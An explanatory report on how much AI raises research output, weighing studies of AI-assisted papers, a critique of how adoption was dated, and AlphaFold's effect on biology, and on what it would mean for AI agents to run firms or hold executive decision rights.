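# AI's effect on research productivity, and the prospect of AI-run firms and AI executives

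## What research productivity and running a firm mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) is now used in research and in deciding what an organisation should do, work that used to belong to highly trained people. Most of the recent change comes from large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text and can produce text and code. Researchers use them to draft manuscripts, fix code, summarise the literature and suggest hypotheses. Companies use them for all kinds of office work, and a few have let one run a small business as a trial.

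People ask how much AI raises the output of scientists, programmers and AI researchers, and whether an AI system could run a company or hold a leadership post. Both questions are easy to answer badly because their terms are vague. "Productivity" can mean papers per scientist or discoveries per dollar, and "AI runs the firm" can mean anything from a company using a forecasting tool to an AI system sitting on its board.

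### Research productivity as a ratio

Economists who study innovation start from an identity, an equation that holds by definition:

growth rate of knowledge = research productivity × research effort

If 100 researchers make a field's useful knowledge grow by 2% a year, the field's research productivity is 0.02 percentage points of growth per researcher. If that productivity halves, the same 100 people produce 1% growth, and the field needs 200 people to get back to 2%. If a new tool doubles it instead, 100 people produce 4% growth.

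In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) measured research productivity across industries, products and firms, and found it falling almost everywhere. Their best-known case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. The doubling continued for half a century, but it now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity has fallen to about one eighteenth of its level then. For the United States economy as a whole, they estimate that research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s and that research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41, halving about every 13 years.

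AI would have to reverse this trend. A tool that doubled research productivity once, and then improved no further, would offset about 13 years of decline, after which productivity would be back where it started. To hold productivity level, AI would have to raise it by a little over 5% every year, indefinitely, and only gains beyond that would count as acceleration.

The decline is disputed. Clancy's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* compares the 2020 paper with complementary evidence from other work and broadly agrees with it. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research*, by Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues (2026), lists the objections that ideas are getting cheaper to produce, that the measurement is flawed, or that technologies have become less disruptive while research itself has stayed as efficient as before. Critics have disputed those objections too. Part of the difficulty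 is how to measure the left-hand side of the identity. Bloom and colleagues count proportional improvements, so going from a thousand transistors to two thousand counts for as much as going from a billion to two billion. Counting transistors added per researcher would instead show productivity rising steeply. The proportional measure is a choice, though one that suits questions about economic growth, which is itself a percentage.

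AI also makes it harder to separate research productivity from research effort. If a laboratory doubles its discoveries with the same staff and a large computing bill, its productivity may have doubled, or it may have put in more effort. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* put the median OpenAI researcher's daily use of AI in October 2026 at $2,400, at the prices outside customers pay. Over 250 working days that comes to $600,000, as much as a very good salary. Bloom and colleagues measure effort by dividing research spending by the wage of skilled workers, so their measure counts the AI bill as extra effort. Output per person can then rise much faster than research productivity.

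### What to count as output

The identity is only as good as its measure of knowledge. An OECD review of technological progress starts from the same problem, that no one can make progress on the question without some measure of "ideas". One solution is to follow a single technology and record what people want from it, such as transistors per chip. That works well where such a number exists, but most of science has none, so analysts fall back on counting what researchers produce.

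A count of papers gives a landmark result and a trivial one the same weight, and it rises when writing gets easier, even if no one has discovered more. Citations are meant to weigh papers by influence, but they measure attention, which favors crowded and fashionable fields, and they take years to build up. Patents cover inventions that someone thought worth protecting legally, but companies keep many good inventions secret and file some patents mainly to obstruct rivals. Most mathematics and basic science can't be patented, and a small minority of patents holds most of the value. Code is the most misleading of the four measures. A skilled programmer may improve a system by deleting half of it, while a tool that writes long-winded code scores well on lines written and changes accepted. These counts don't measure what matters, which is whether the software works and whether anyone uses it.

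Castellacci and colleagues compare five ways of measuring research productivity and find that they do not rise and fall together. Papers per researcher have risen sharply, citations have shifted towards AI-assisted work, and controlled experiments on writing and coding tasks show clear gains. Measures of novelty and disruption show no similar gains, and breakthroughs have not kept pace with the volume of publications. Castellacci and colleagues call this the "production-progress gap", a term from the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan. They also note that the indicators AI pushes up are the ones universities and funders find easiest to count. A rise in any one count is therefore weak evidence that research productivity has risen, especially where AI has made the thing being counted easy to produce.

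### Augmentation, automation and agents

AI can raise output by helping a person do a task (augmentation) or by doing the task in the person's place (automation). A chemist who asks a model for ten candidate compounds and picks one to test is using augmentation. If the system picks the compound, orders the ingredients, has a robot run the test and sends the chemist the result, it has automated that part of the work.

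The distinction applies to individual tasks, and AI's success can vary widely across the tasks that make up a job. In OpenAI's figures for its own research, agents working alone succeeded at an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring the training of a model, 35% of those that involved launching it, and 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. Castellacci and colleagues describe a model of academic work by Grafström (2025) in which AI takes over some tasks but increases the load of those that need human judgement and creates new ones, such as checking its output. In that model, researchers probably end up working more. The steps that people still do can also become bottlenecks, which are steps that AI has not sped up and that limit the speed of the whole process.

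Even inside the companies that build AI, most of the gain so far seems to come from augmentation. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that human researchers were still in control and that much of the acceleration came from their use of AI as a research assistant, with some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. Outsiders cannot check this properly because Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential material from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

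Automating a task that takes more than a single exchange usually requires an AI agent, a system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as email, code and payments. An agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, which is ordinary software that connects the model to its tools. The model receives the goal and a description of the situation, then produces an instruction, such as to run a program or send a message. The scaffold carries out the instruction and returns the result to the model, which produces the next instruction. This repeats until the model signals that the task is finished or the agent reaches a limit on time or cost. An agent can send a complaint to a supplier, read the reply and order from someone else, whereas a chatbot that suggests how to word the complaint leaves a person to send it.

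### Three senses in which AI might run a firm

Authority in an ordinary company is spread over several roles:

- An owner holds shares in the company and has a claim on its profits.
- The board of directors, which the shareholders elect, appoints the chief executive and approves the largest decisions.
- The chief executive directs the company from day to day and answers to the board.
- A manager directs one part of the company within limits set from above.

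Decision rights, meaning the authority to settle matters such as prices, hiring or spending, pass down this chain. Suppose a bakery company brings in an AI system to help price its bread. In the weakest sense of "AI runs the firm", the system is an adviser that forecasts demand and proposes a price, which a manager accepts or rejects. In a stronger sense, the system holds the decision rights. It changes the price without prior approval, and the manager may find out only afterwards. In a third, legal sense, the company's official records would name the system as a director or officer, and it would owe a fiduciary duty, the legal duty to act with care and loyalty for the company. Whether any country's law permits this is a separate question.

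A company could give an AI system a grand title for publicity and let it decide nothing. The opposite case, in which the system makes the decisions without the title, is probably more important because it can arise without anyone choosing it. Economists who study organisations distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what happens. A manager who has approved an AI system's last 500 price proposals without reading them still has formal authority, but the system has the real authority. Job titles don't show who has real authority. A better test is how often a person overrules the system, and whether that person would know enough to do so.

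The useful definitions of an AI-run firm and an AI executive are based on who has the right to make decisions. An AI-run firm is a business in which an AI system makes most of the operating decisions, regardless of who owns it or does the physical work. An AI executive is an AI system that holds the decision rights of a senior manager, with or without the legal title. Both definitions still apply if people can take those rights back, just as a board can dismiss a human chief executive.

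### What agents could do by late 2026

The most widely quoted measure of what agents can do is the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an agent succeeds at a stated rate. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and times the successful attempts. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human time. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The horizon measures how hard a task the agent can manage, not how long the agent works, and agents typically finish several times faster than a person would. An agent's success rate can also vary widely among tasks of the same length. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and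 on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

By 2026 the horizons had reached the limit of what the tasks could measure. METR's updated task set of January 2026 contained only 31 tasks that would take a person eight hours or more, up from 14 (METR, 2026). When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours "are unreliable with our current task suite". At the stricter standard of 80% success, that model's horizon was about four hours. On 20 November METR published a successor with far longer and more open-ended tasks, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some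 capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models remained weaker at judgement than at coding. When asked to design new tests of AI systems, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful. They also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time, which METR had put at about 131 days for models since 2023, moved by less than 10% in every variation. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a separate problem with the trend. For AI systems, tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder than tasks that take 2 minutes, so raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than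 raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth in horizons may therefore have required little improvement in the AI systems.

The larger doubt is whether the tasks resemble real work. METR acknowledges that they are cleaner than most jobs because they are self-contained, well specified and scored automatically. Figures from inside AI companies are lower. Between March and October 2026, the estimated success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates the 80% horizon on such work at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment in the agents' favour, and about 9 minutes at Google. He calculates that estimates extrapolated from the benchmarks are 33 and 41 times too long, respectively.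 Some of that gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project, and an expert who knows it may work up to ten times faster. Even after correcting for the full factor of ten, the benchmark estimates are still three to four times too long, and this is for research tasks in software, where agents are strongest.

Running a company is even further from METR's tasks, for a reason that also applies to research. Developers have made models good at coding and mathematics largely through reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards success and works best when a computer can check the answer at once. Nobody can check at once whether a laboratory has chosen the right problem, or whether a bakery should open a second shop. AI's effect on research and the prospect of AI-run firms both depend on how much of this kind of skilled judgement people can hand over. Both also raise the question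 of who gains. If a laboratory makes twice as many discoveries with the same staff, its scientists, its funders and the supplier of its AI all have some claim on the gain. When a firm gives an AI agent the right to make a manager's decisions, authority passes from the manager to the agent and, through it, to whoever writes its instructions.

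## Whether scientists who use AI produce more and better papers

Most of the evidence on whether AI makes scientists more productive concerns papers. Databases record nearly every paper with its authors and date, and software can look for the traces that language models leave in text. Asking a model to debug an analysis or suggest an experiment usually leaves no such trace. The large studies therefore mostly measure the effect of AI-assisted writing, which is only one of the ways AI might help scientists.

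### The jump in preprints

The central estimate comes from *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, which Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues published in *Science* in December 2025. They collected 2.1 million preprints (manuscripts that authors post online, usually before peer review) from the repositories arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (the life sciences) and SSRN (social science, law and the humanities).

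Authors rarely say whether they used AI, so the team inferred it from their abstracts. The team had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023, then compared how often each word appeared in the human and rewritten versions. It used those frequencies to estimate how closely later abstracts resembled the model's prose. An author counted as an adopter from the month of their first abstract that scored above a threshold. The team then tracked the monthly output of 168,553 authors between January 2022 and mid-2024 using difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group exposed to something with the change in an unexposed group. It left out the core AI subfields, where output was growing rapidly anyway.

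After adopting AI, authors posted 36.2% more preprints on arXiv, 52.9% more on bioRxiv and 59.8% more on SSRN than similar authors who had not adopted it. The gains were larger for people who probably find English harder to write. For authors with Asian names at institutions in Asia, they were 37.7%, 89.3% and 88.9% respectively, compared with 23.7%, 40.0% and 46.2% for authors with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries. Names are a crude guide to first language, but the pattern makes sense because a tool that writes fluent English saves the most time for people who struggle to write it themselves.

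### How the first flagged paper inflates the gain

In *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models* (May 2026), the economists Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet argue that the way this design dates AI adoption would produce an apparent gain even if AI had no effect.

Suppose the detector flags each paper with probability p, whatever its author actually did. An author who posts n papers in a month then has at least one flagged with probability

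1 − (1 − p)^n

If each paper independently has a 14.7% chance of making its author an "adopter", an author with five papers that month has a 55% chance of becoming one, compared with 14.7% for an author with one paper. Authors therefore tend to enter the adopter group in months when they have more papers than usual.

The month before adoption has the opposite problem. Adoption means the first flag, so the preceding month cannot contain a flagged paper, and that condition rules out many busy months. If an author's papers arrive at random around a steady average of μ a month, the expected number in the month before adoption is only μ(1 − p), as if someone had deleted every paper that the detector would have flagged. No such condition applies to the months after adoption, and the average goes back to μ. The original analysis measured output after adoption against the month just before it, so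 it would report a gain of

log μ − log(μ(1 − p)) = −log(1 − p)

although the author's habits had not changed. With p at 0.147, this comes to 0.159 log points. A log point is a difference in natural logarithms, and 0.159 of them is a rise of about 17%.

On the same assumptions, an author who averages one paper every two months and never uses AI has an expected output of 0.43 papers in the month before the first flag, 1.46 in the month of the flag, and the usual 0.5 in every month after it. The published chart left out the month of adoption. When Renault and colleagues ran the original code with that month included, output rose sharply in it, as their account predicts.

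They also simulated 100,000 authors whose output never responded to AI. A standard statistical test wrongly found a positive effect 99.8% of the time when they dated adoption by the first flag, and 4.9% of the time when they assigned adoption dates at random. They then repeated the arXiv analysis on real data. Their version of the detector gave an average gain of 0.36 log points. A rule that flagged any abstract containing "data", "paper" or "find" gave 0.37, and random flags gave 0.30. The original detector gave 0.11 for January 2020 to June 2022, before ChatGPT existed.

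The original team replied in August with *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2026). They accept that the distortion is real but dispute its size. They argue in part that the placebo tests may pick up some real effect of AI. If AI did cause a burst of papers, almost any rule that responds to the number of papers would date adoption to the start of the burst, whether or not it could recognise AI prose. This objection has some force against the keyword and random flags, but it doesn't apply to the test on pre-ChatGPT data, where there was no AI effect to pick up. However, the detector flagged fewer papers in that period, so the distortion should have been smaller.

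The size of the distortion depends on p, so a fair test compares the detector with a random flag that marks the same share of papers. The detector's looser threshold flagged 14.7% of papers, and the detector's gain exceeded the random flag's by 0.119 log points (95% confidence interval 0.068 to 0.169). A stricter threshold flagged 5.4%, and the difference was 0.183 log points.

Kusumegi and colleagues also made a more cautious comparison, matching newly flagged authors to others who had posted the same number of papers that month but had no flagged paper yet. The same distortion then affects both groups and largely cancels out. Some of the comparison authors later used AI themselves, so if AI does raise output, this method understates the gain. It still gave a pooled estimate of 0.068 log points.

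| Estimate | Log points | Percentage gain |
|---|---|---|
| Original arXiv result | 0.309 | 36.2% |
| False gain from the formula, p = 0.147 | 0.159 | 17% |
| Excess over a random flag, looser threshold | 0.119 | 13% |
| Excess over a random flag, stricter threshold | 0.183 | 20% |
| Cautious comparison group | 0.068 | 7% |

Other checks in the reply support the same conclusion. Authors flagged in 2023 posted 17.3% more papers in the first half of 2024 than in the first half of 2022. This comparison avoids the dating problem but includes any general rise in submissions. The same comparison on pre-ChatGPT data showed a change of roughly zero. The reply also cites Gartenberg and colleagues (2026), who found an association in the same direction using different data and a different method.

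A positive association remains after all this, probably between 7% and 25% on these designs, for the models that scientists had up to mid-2024. The headline 36.2% is not a reliable estimate of what AI added. Compared with the 0.36 in Renault and colleagues' replication, an excess of 0.119 would mean that about two thirds of the apparent gain came from the dating rule, though this fraction is rough because the two teams' data differ slightly. The larger figures for bioRxiv and SSRN rest on the same rule, but Renault and colleagues re-estimated only arXiv, so nobody has shown how far those figures should come down.

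AI may not have caused even the smaller gain. Selection, the error that arises when people who adopt a tool already differed from those who did not, affects all of these designs. For example, a scientist who has just finished a run of experiments may turn to ChatGPT because they have several papers to write, and their output would have risen anyway. The original paper warned against a causal reading, and the reply also says that none of its estimates is causal.

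Under this formula, the false gain grows with the share of papers flagged, and that share is likely to be higher in groups that use AI more for their English. If the detector flagged 25% of one group's papers and 10% of another's, the dating rule alone would give them gains of 33% and 11%. This could explain some of the gap between Asian-named and Caucasian-named authors, so the claim that AI helps people more when they write in a second language needs other evidence.

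### Peer-reviewed papers in the social sciences

Preprints have not passed peer review, so a rise in preprints could consist of manuscripts that no journal would accept. *GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance* (Filimonovic, Rutzer and Wunsch, 2026) instead examines journal articles in economics, psychology and the other social sciences from 2019 to 2025. The team started with 65 word stems that earlier work had linked to AI-assisted text and kept the twelve whose frequency had at least tripled between 2021 and 2025. They classified a researcher as an AI-assisted writer if words with those stems made up a larger share of the researcher's titles and abstracts after ChatGPT's release than before. They then matched each of 53,709 such researchers to another with a similar publication record, career length, field and linguistic distance from English.

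The AI-assisted writers published 19% more papers than matched authors in 2023, 42% more in 2024 and 72% more in 2025. The average matched author published 0.64 papers in 2022, so a 72% gain is about 0.46 extra papers a year. The 2025 gain was 97% in countries whose languages are far from English and 57% in English-speaking countries. It was also larger for early-career researchers.

The average prestige of the journals rose by only about 1%, or 0.04 points on a base of 3.9, on a standard score that weights a journal's citations by where they come from. This effect disappeared when the team classified authors by their single-authored papers alone, the only ones in which the words can be traced to a particular person. The score of the most prestigious journal an author published in each year rose by 5%, and that of the least prestigious fell by 3%, but publishing more papers tends to widen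 this range anyway. After the team adjusted for the number of papers, the rise shrank to 2.8% and the fall was no longer statistically significant.

The 81% rise in publications in the top 5% of journals is better evidence about quality than preprint counts are. If AI had mainly helped people produce weak manuscripts, the extra papers would probably have appeared in minor journals. Journal prestige is still only a proxy for quality, because publication shows that a paper satisfied editors and reviewers, many of whom were seeing AI-polished prose for the first time, but is weak evidence that its findings are correct.

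The 72% figure is hard to trust, for a reason similar to the one Renault and colleagues gave. An author whose earlier abstracts contained none of the twelve words counts as an AI-assisted writer if one of them appears even once after 2022. If each later paper has a 20% chance of containing one, an author with two later papers has a 36% chance of being classified that way, and an author with eight has an 83% chance. Prolific authors are therefore more likely to end up in the AI group, and less prolific ones in the comparison group. Matching authors on their output before 2023 doesn't fix this, because the classification depends on their output afterwards. Filimonovic and colleagues acknowledge that this may bias their estimate upwards. Their alternative definitions gave gains of 52% to 88% for 2025, but most of those definitions have the same problem.

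### A randomised trial of AI feedback

Randomly assigning who gets AI help avoids the selection problem. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) did this with manuscript feedback in *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale*. They randomly selected about half of 31,020 preprints first posted on arXiv between January and June 2024 and emailed each preprint's authors a private link to a review of the manuscript, title suggestions and a grammar check, all written by a language model. The other preprints' authors received nothing. The team then counted how many revised versions appeared within a month.

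Papers in the feedback group had 12.55% more revisions than those in the control group. That is one extra revision for every 200 papers, or around 80 across the 15,542 papers that received feedback. Few authors revise a preprint in any given month (the control group's rate was about one revision per 25 papers), so a small absolute change is a large percentage change. Many authors may never have opened the link, so the effect on those who read the comments could be larger.

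The effect was statistically significant for authors outside English-speaking countries (19.9% more revisions), authors with less cited work (20.2%) and authors earlier in their careers (18.9%), as well as for papers with shorter reference lists. For more advantaged authors, the estimates were small and indistinguishable from zero. A significant result in one group and a non-significant one in another don't prove that the groups differ, but the consistent pattern suggests that they do. This is some evidence from a randomised experiment that AI helps most where other help is scarce.

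The trial's main weakness is that it measured revisions, which show only that an author went back to the manuscript. A revision might correct an error in the analysis, or just add a missing reference and a better title. Authors have usually done the research before they post a preprint, so revisions change how they report it far more often than what they found. Wang and colleagues compared the old and new versions and saw some tendency towards substantive changes, but they call that analysis exploratory. The control group received no email, so part of the effect could come from reminding authors about their papers. The trial shows that AI comments can lead scientists to revise their papers. It doesn't show whether the papers got better, and it didn't measure whether anyone discovered more.

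### Polished prose and the load on reviewers

Good writing used to be some evidence of good research, because it takes time and a command of the subject, and people who wrote carefully had often worked carefully too. Kusumegi and colleagues tested whether this still holds. They measured the complexity of each text by the length of its sentences and words, and used publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024 as a rough sign of quality. More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among papers with no sign of AI, but a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. Scores that expert reviewers gave to 7,243 submissions to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, showed the same pattern.

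This result depends much less on the disputed dating rule, because it compares papers rather than comparing authors before and after a date. It shows that readers can no longer use sophisticated writing as a clue to quality, and that among AI-assisted papers such writing has become, if anything, a mild sign of lower quality. It does not establish that AI-assisted papers are worse on average. One plausible reason for the pattern is that authors with less to report rely more on the model, though the data can't confirm this.

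*When AI Meets Science* (2026) reports that papers based on AI attract more citations than others and are also more likely to be retracted. The exceptions are computer science and some other physical sciences and engineering fields, where retraction rates do not differ. Retraction is an ambiguous measure of quality because it depends on how closely people check a paper as well as how bad it is.

Reviewers are losing this shortcut at a time when they have more to read. In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed 2.5 million full papers from 2015 to 2025 and found that the number of papers in computer science and physics grew faster after 2022. The change in mathematics was slight, and a jump in the biomedical fields in 2023 was probably a rebound from the pandemic. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes an analysis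 of more than 2.1 million preprint records, in which Qi and colleagues found that researchers submitted and revised manuscripts faster after ChatGPT's release, especially in computational fields, though other changes in the same period could have contributed.

Each extra submission needs several reviewers. ICLR's 7,243 submissions in 2024 required about 28,000 reports, nearly four apiece, so a 20% rise in submissions would have required about 5,600 more reports. Most reviewers are themselves working scientists, so they spend part of the time AI saves them in writing on reviewing what others have written with it. Some reviewers pass that work to AI as well. Filimonovic and colleagues cite an estimate that language models accounted for up to 17% of the text in reviews at AI conferences. Kusumegi and colleagues suggest that specialised AI reviewers could check claims and flag inconsistent methods.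 They also worry that hurried editors will fall back on an author's reputation and institution, which would hurt the researchers whom AI has helped to write better English.

Kapoor and Narayanan's production-progress gap is older than language models. Publications multiplied over the same decades that research productivity fell, by Bloom and colleagues' measure. AI could widen the gap. If a field doubles its papers but the share containing a real advance halves, the field advances no faster, and its researchers must read twice as much to find the same number of advances. In *AI won’t fix a broken system*, the neuroscientist and journalist Tim Requarth quotes an analysis that compares speeding up science with AI to "adding lanes to a highway when the slowdown is actually caused by a tollbooth".

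Writing may have been the main obstacle for some researchers, such as a scientist in Jakarta or Cairo with sound results but limited English. Each extra paper from such a scientist adds results that would otherwise have gone unpublished. A well-connected laboratory at an English-speaking university is more likely to be slowed by choosing a good problem and getting an experiment to work. The trial of AI feedback found no measurable effect in this second group, which is consistent with that explanation, although it tested only one kind of help.

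### Whether AI narrows the range of research

A more serious worry is that AI pulls scientists towards the same problems. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, by Hao, Xu and colleagues (*Nature*, January 2026), provides the main evidence. It analyses 41.3 million papers from six natural sciences, published between 1980 and 2025. The team trained a language model to recognise from titles and abstracts which papers used AI as a research method, and found 310,957, or 0.75% of the total. Most used an older kind of AI, typically neural networks to classify images or statistical learning to find patterns in data. Chatbots appear only at the end of the period.

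Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not, received 4.84 times as many citations, and led their first research project 1.37 years earlier. In physics, AI users received an average of 183 citations a year, compared with 51 for other physicists, according to Physics World's *Using AI boosts scientific productivity and career prospects, finds study* (2026). Papers that used AI also had smaller teams, mostly because they had fewer junior scientists, with an average of 1.99 per team compared with 2.89 for other papers.

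As a group, however, AI papers covered a narrower range of subjects than other papers. To measure range, Hao and colleagues converted each paper into a point in a 768-dimensional space where papers on similar subjects lie close together, then compared how wide a region samples of AI papers and other papers covered. The AI samples covered 4.63% less, and they were narrower in all six sciences and in more than 70% of about 200 subfields. AI papers also prompted 22% less follow-on engagement among scientists. The team's explanation is that AI methods need data, so scientists who use them gather where data is plentiful. The team also tested other explanations, including how much funding or attention a topic already had, and found almost no relation.

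The career figures have a large selection problem. Laboratories that adopt new methods early tend to have more money, more computing power and more ambitious staff. The team still found an advantage when it compared scientists with similar early careers, and infers that AI itself contributes, but those scientists may not have had similar resources later. The counting problem also returns, because scientists who publish more have more chances to be classed as AI users. If every paper had the same 0.75% chance of using AI, an author of three papers would have about a 2% chance of being classed as an AI user, and an author of thirty about 20%. AI users would then look highly productive even if AI had no effect. Filimonovic and colleagues say this bias could affect this analysis, the preprint study and their own.

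The claim that AI narrows science has a different selection problem, which is that AI suits some subjects better than others. Papers that use electron microscopes would also cover less ground than a random sample of science, but that wouldn't mean the microscope had narrowed science. To show that AI narrows research, a study would have to find that a field became less varied as AI spread through it, or that individual scientists gave up unusual topics when they adopted AI. Comparing AI papers with other papers shows only that AI work is more clustered. And because AI papers were under 1% of the total, even marked clustering among them would hardly affect the range of science as a whole. *When AI Meets Science* also finds AI research concentrated in fewer topics, with the same limitation.

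To test whether papers were becoming more alike, Bekkerman and colleagues drew random pairs of papers from each field for every year from 2015 to 2025 and measured how much their vocabulary and technical terms overlapped. In physics and mathematics, the average overlap hardly changed. Computer science papers became more alike as the field converged on deep learning, but this trend began well before ChatGPT, was almost linear, and slowed slightly after 2021. In the health and life sciences, variety seemed to fall sharply after 2022. Most of that fall disappeared when the team removed 105 stock phrases from licensing notices and author-contribution statements, which journals had been standardising.

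Their measure might miss a modest shift towards popular topics, because two random papers share so few terms that the distance between them is always near its maximum. The team attributes a small remaining decline in the biomedical fields to stock phrases it had missed. Still, a strong narrowing effect from language models should have appeared somewhere in 2.5 million papers, and none had appeared by 2025.

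Kusumegi and colleagues found that authors who adopted language models then cited 11.9% more books, and that their references were about four and a half months newer and slightly less cited than before. This looks like the opposite of narrowing. These averages are less exposed to the dating problem than the output figures, because writing more papers doesn't by itself make an author's references newer. A second test doesn't rely on the detector. After Microsoft added an AI chat tool to Bing in February 2023, people who reached arXiv through Bing began to open more books and more recent, less cited papers than people who came through Google.

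This does not refute Hao and colleagues, because a scientist can cite obscure books in a paper on the most crowded topic in the field. The technologies also differ. A chatbot that searches the literature can find work its user would have missed, but a neural network that needs a million labelled images is useless to a biologist studying an organism nobody has photographed. Work that uses AI is not necessarily less original, either. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) associates AI use with higher scores on two measures of novelty, though it too does not show that AI is the cause.

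If research narrows because scientists are drawn to plentiful data, AI that supplies missing data should broaden it. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) found this effect in one prominent case. Basic research shifted towards less-studied proteins after predictions from AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, became available.

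## What AlphaFold changed in biology

AlphaFold is unusually useful for studying AI's effect on science because it performs one well-defined task and arrived almost without warning. In July 2021 Google DeepMind, which built it, gave every biologist free access to predictions of protein structures that had previously required expensive experiments to determine. Economists can therefore study how the rest of biology changed when one step of the research became nearly free.

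### What a protein structure used to cost

Proteins carry out most of the functions of living cells. Each is a chain built from 20 kinds of amino acid. The chain folds into a three-dimensional structure, which determines what the protein can do. HIV, for example, needs an enzyme called HIV-1 protease to replicate. After biologists worked out the enzyme's structure in 1989, chemists designed molecules to fit into it and block it, and one of these became an approved drug in 1995.

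Reading a protein's amino acid sequence from DNA is cheap, but finding its structure by experiment takes months or years and costs around $100,000 or more. Most attempts fail. Mohnen and Gans (2026) report in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge* that even a large American programme designed for efficiency published structures for fewer than 3% of the proteins it chose. Between the 1970s and AlphaFold's release, biologists solved the structures of about 130,000 distinct proteins, less than 0.1% of those known.

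AlphaFold2, the version released in 2021, predicts a protein's structure from its amino acid sequence. It compares related sequences from many species to find statistical patterns that indicate which amino acids end up close together in the folded chain. Its accuracy surprised the field. In a contest held every two years, teams predict structures that experimenters have solved but not yet published. Until 2016 the winners' average score rarely exceeded 40 out of 100. DeepMind's first AlphaFold scored nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold2 scored nearly 90 in 2020, roughly the level the judges considered equivalent to an experimental result. DeepMind released 365,000 predictions in July 2021 and more than 200 million a year later.

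The value of AlphaFold's 200 million predicted structures depends on what scientists have done with them. That many structures would have cost $20 trillion at the old price, but nobody would have paid that, so the figure doesn't show what the predictions are worth.

Everyone gained access to AlphaFold at the same time, so there is no comparison group of biologists without it. Hill and Stein compare proteins instead. Of the 547,000 well-documented proteins in their main sample, 8% already had an experimental structure, so a prediction added little to what biologists knew about them, but it added a lot for the other 92%. If the predictions mattered, research on the unsolved proteins should have grown faster after 2021 than research on the solved ones.

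### Why experimenters kept working

Hill and Stein found no fall after July 2021 in the number of structures that structural biologists deposited in the Protein Data Bank, the field's public archive. These biologists determine structures by experiment, and they seemed the people AlphaFold was most likely to replace. The number of papers reporting these structures also held steady, including in *Cell*, *Nature* and *Science*. By early 2024, more than 60% of new deposits used data collected after AlphaFold's release, so biologists were not just finishing old projects. They had not shifted to proteins that AlphaFold predicts badly either, since its average confidence in the proteins they chose fell by only one point on a 100-point scale. However, Hill and Stein note that Qian (2026) found a shift away from the best-predicted proteins within narrow protein classes.

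AlphaFold changed how researchers did the experiments. About three quarters of the structures came from X-ray crystallography, in which researchers grow a crystal of the protein, fire X-rays at it and work out the structure from the pattern of scattered rays. The pattern records how strong the scattered waves are but not their phases (how their peaks line up), and researchers need both to calculate the structure. The usual solution, called molecular replacement, uses the known structure of a similar protein as a template. As a rule of thumb, the two proteins should share at least 30% of their sequence. Before 2021, researchers often had to use slower methods when no similar protein had a known structure.

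An AlphaFold prediction can serve as the template instead. Before the release, just under 50% of X-ray structures of proteins with no measurable similarity to any solved protein used molecular replacement. That share then rose by 21 percentage points. For proteins with a close solved relative, the share had been above 90% and rose by only five to seven points. By early 2024, researchers reported starting from an AlphaFold prediction for more than half of the template-based structures without a solved relative, compared with about 10% of those with one. The change appeared just after the release and mainly where biologists had lacked a template, which is strong evidence that AlphaFold caused it.

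The number of structures did not clearly rise, even if this step became easier. One reason is that 87% of the proteins biologists were solving already had a relative close enough to serve as a template, so AlphaFold supplied a missing one for only about one in eight. AlphaFold also does not help purify a protein or grow the crystal, and these steps became the bottleneck, if they were not already.

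That still leaves the question of why anyone pays for an experiment when a free prediction exists. Hill and Stein offer several explanations:

- **Incentives.** Structural biologists have spent years learning these methods, and many have tenure, so they may carry on past the point where their experiments are useful. Leading journals still publish the results, which counts somewhat against this, though the editors and reviewers may share the same habits.
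- **Trust.** AlphaFold makes mistakes even when its confidence is high. Hill and Stein cite a comparison of about 100 structures by Terwilliger and colleagues (2024), who estimated that around 10% of the amino acids AlphaFold placed "very confidently" were meaningfully out of place. Experiments may become less necessary as the models improve.
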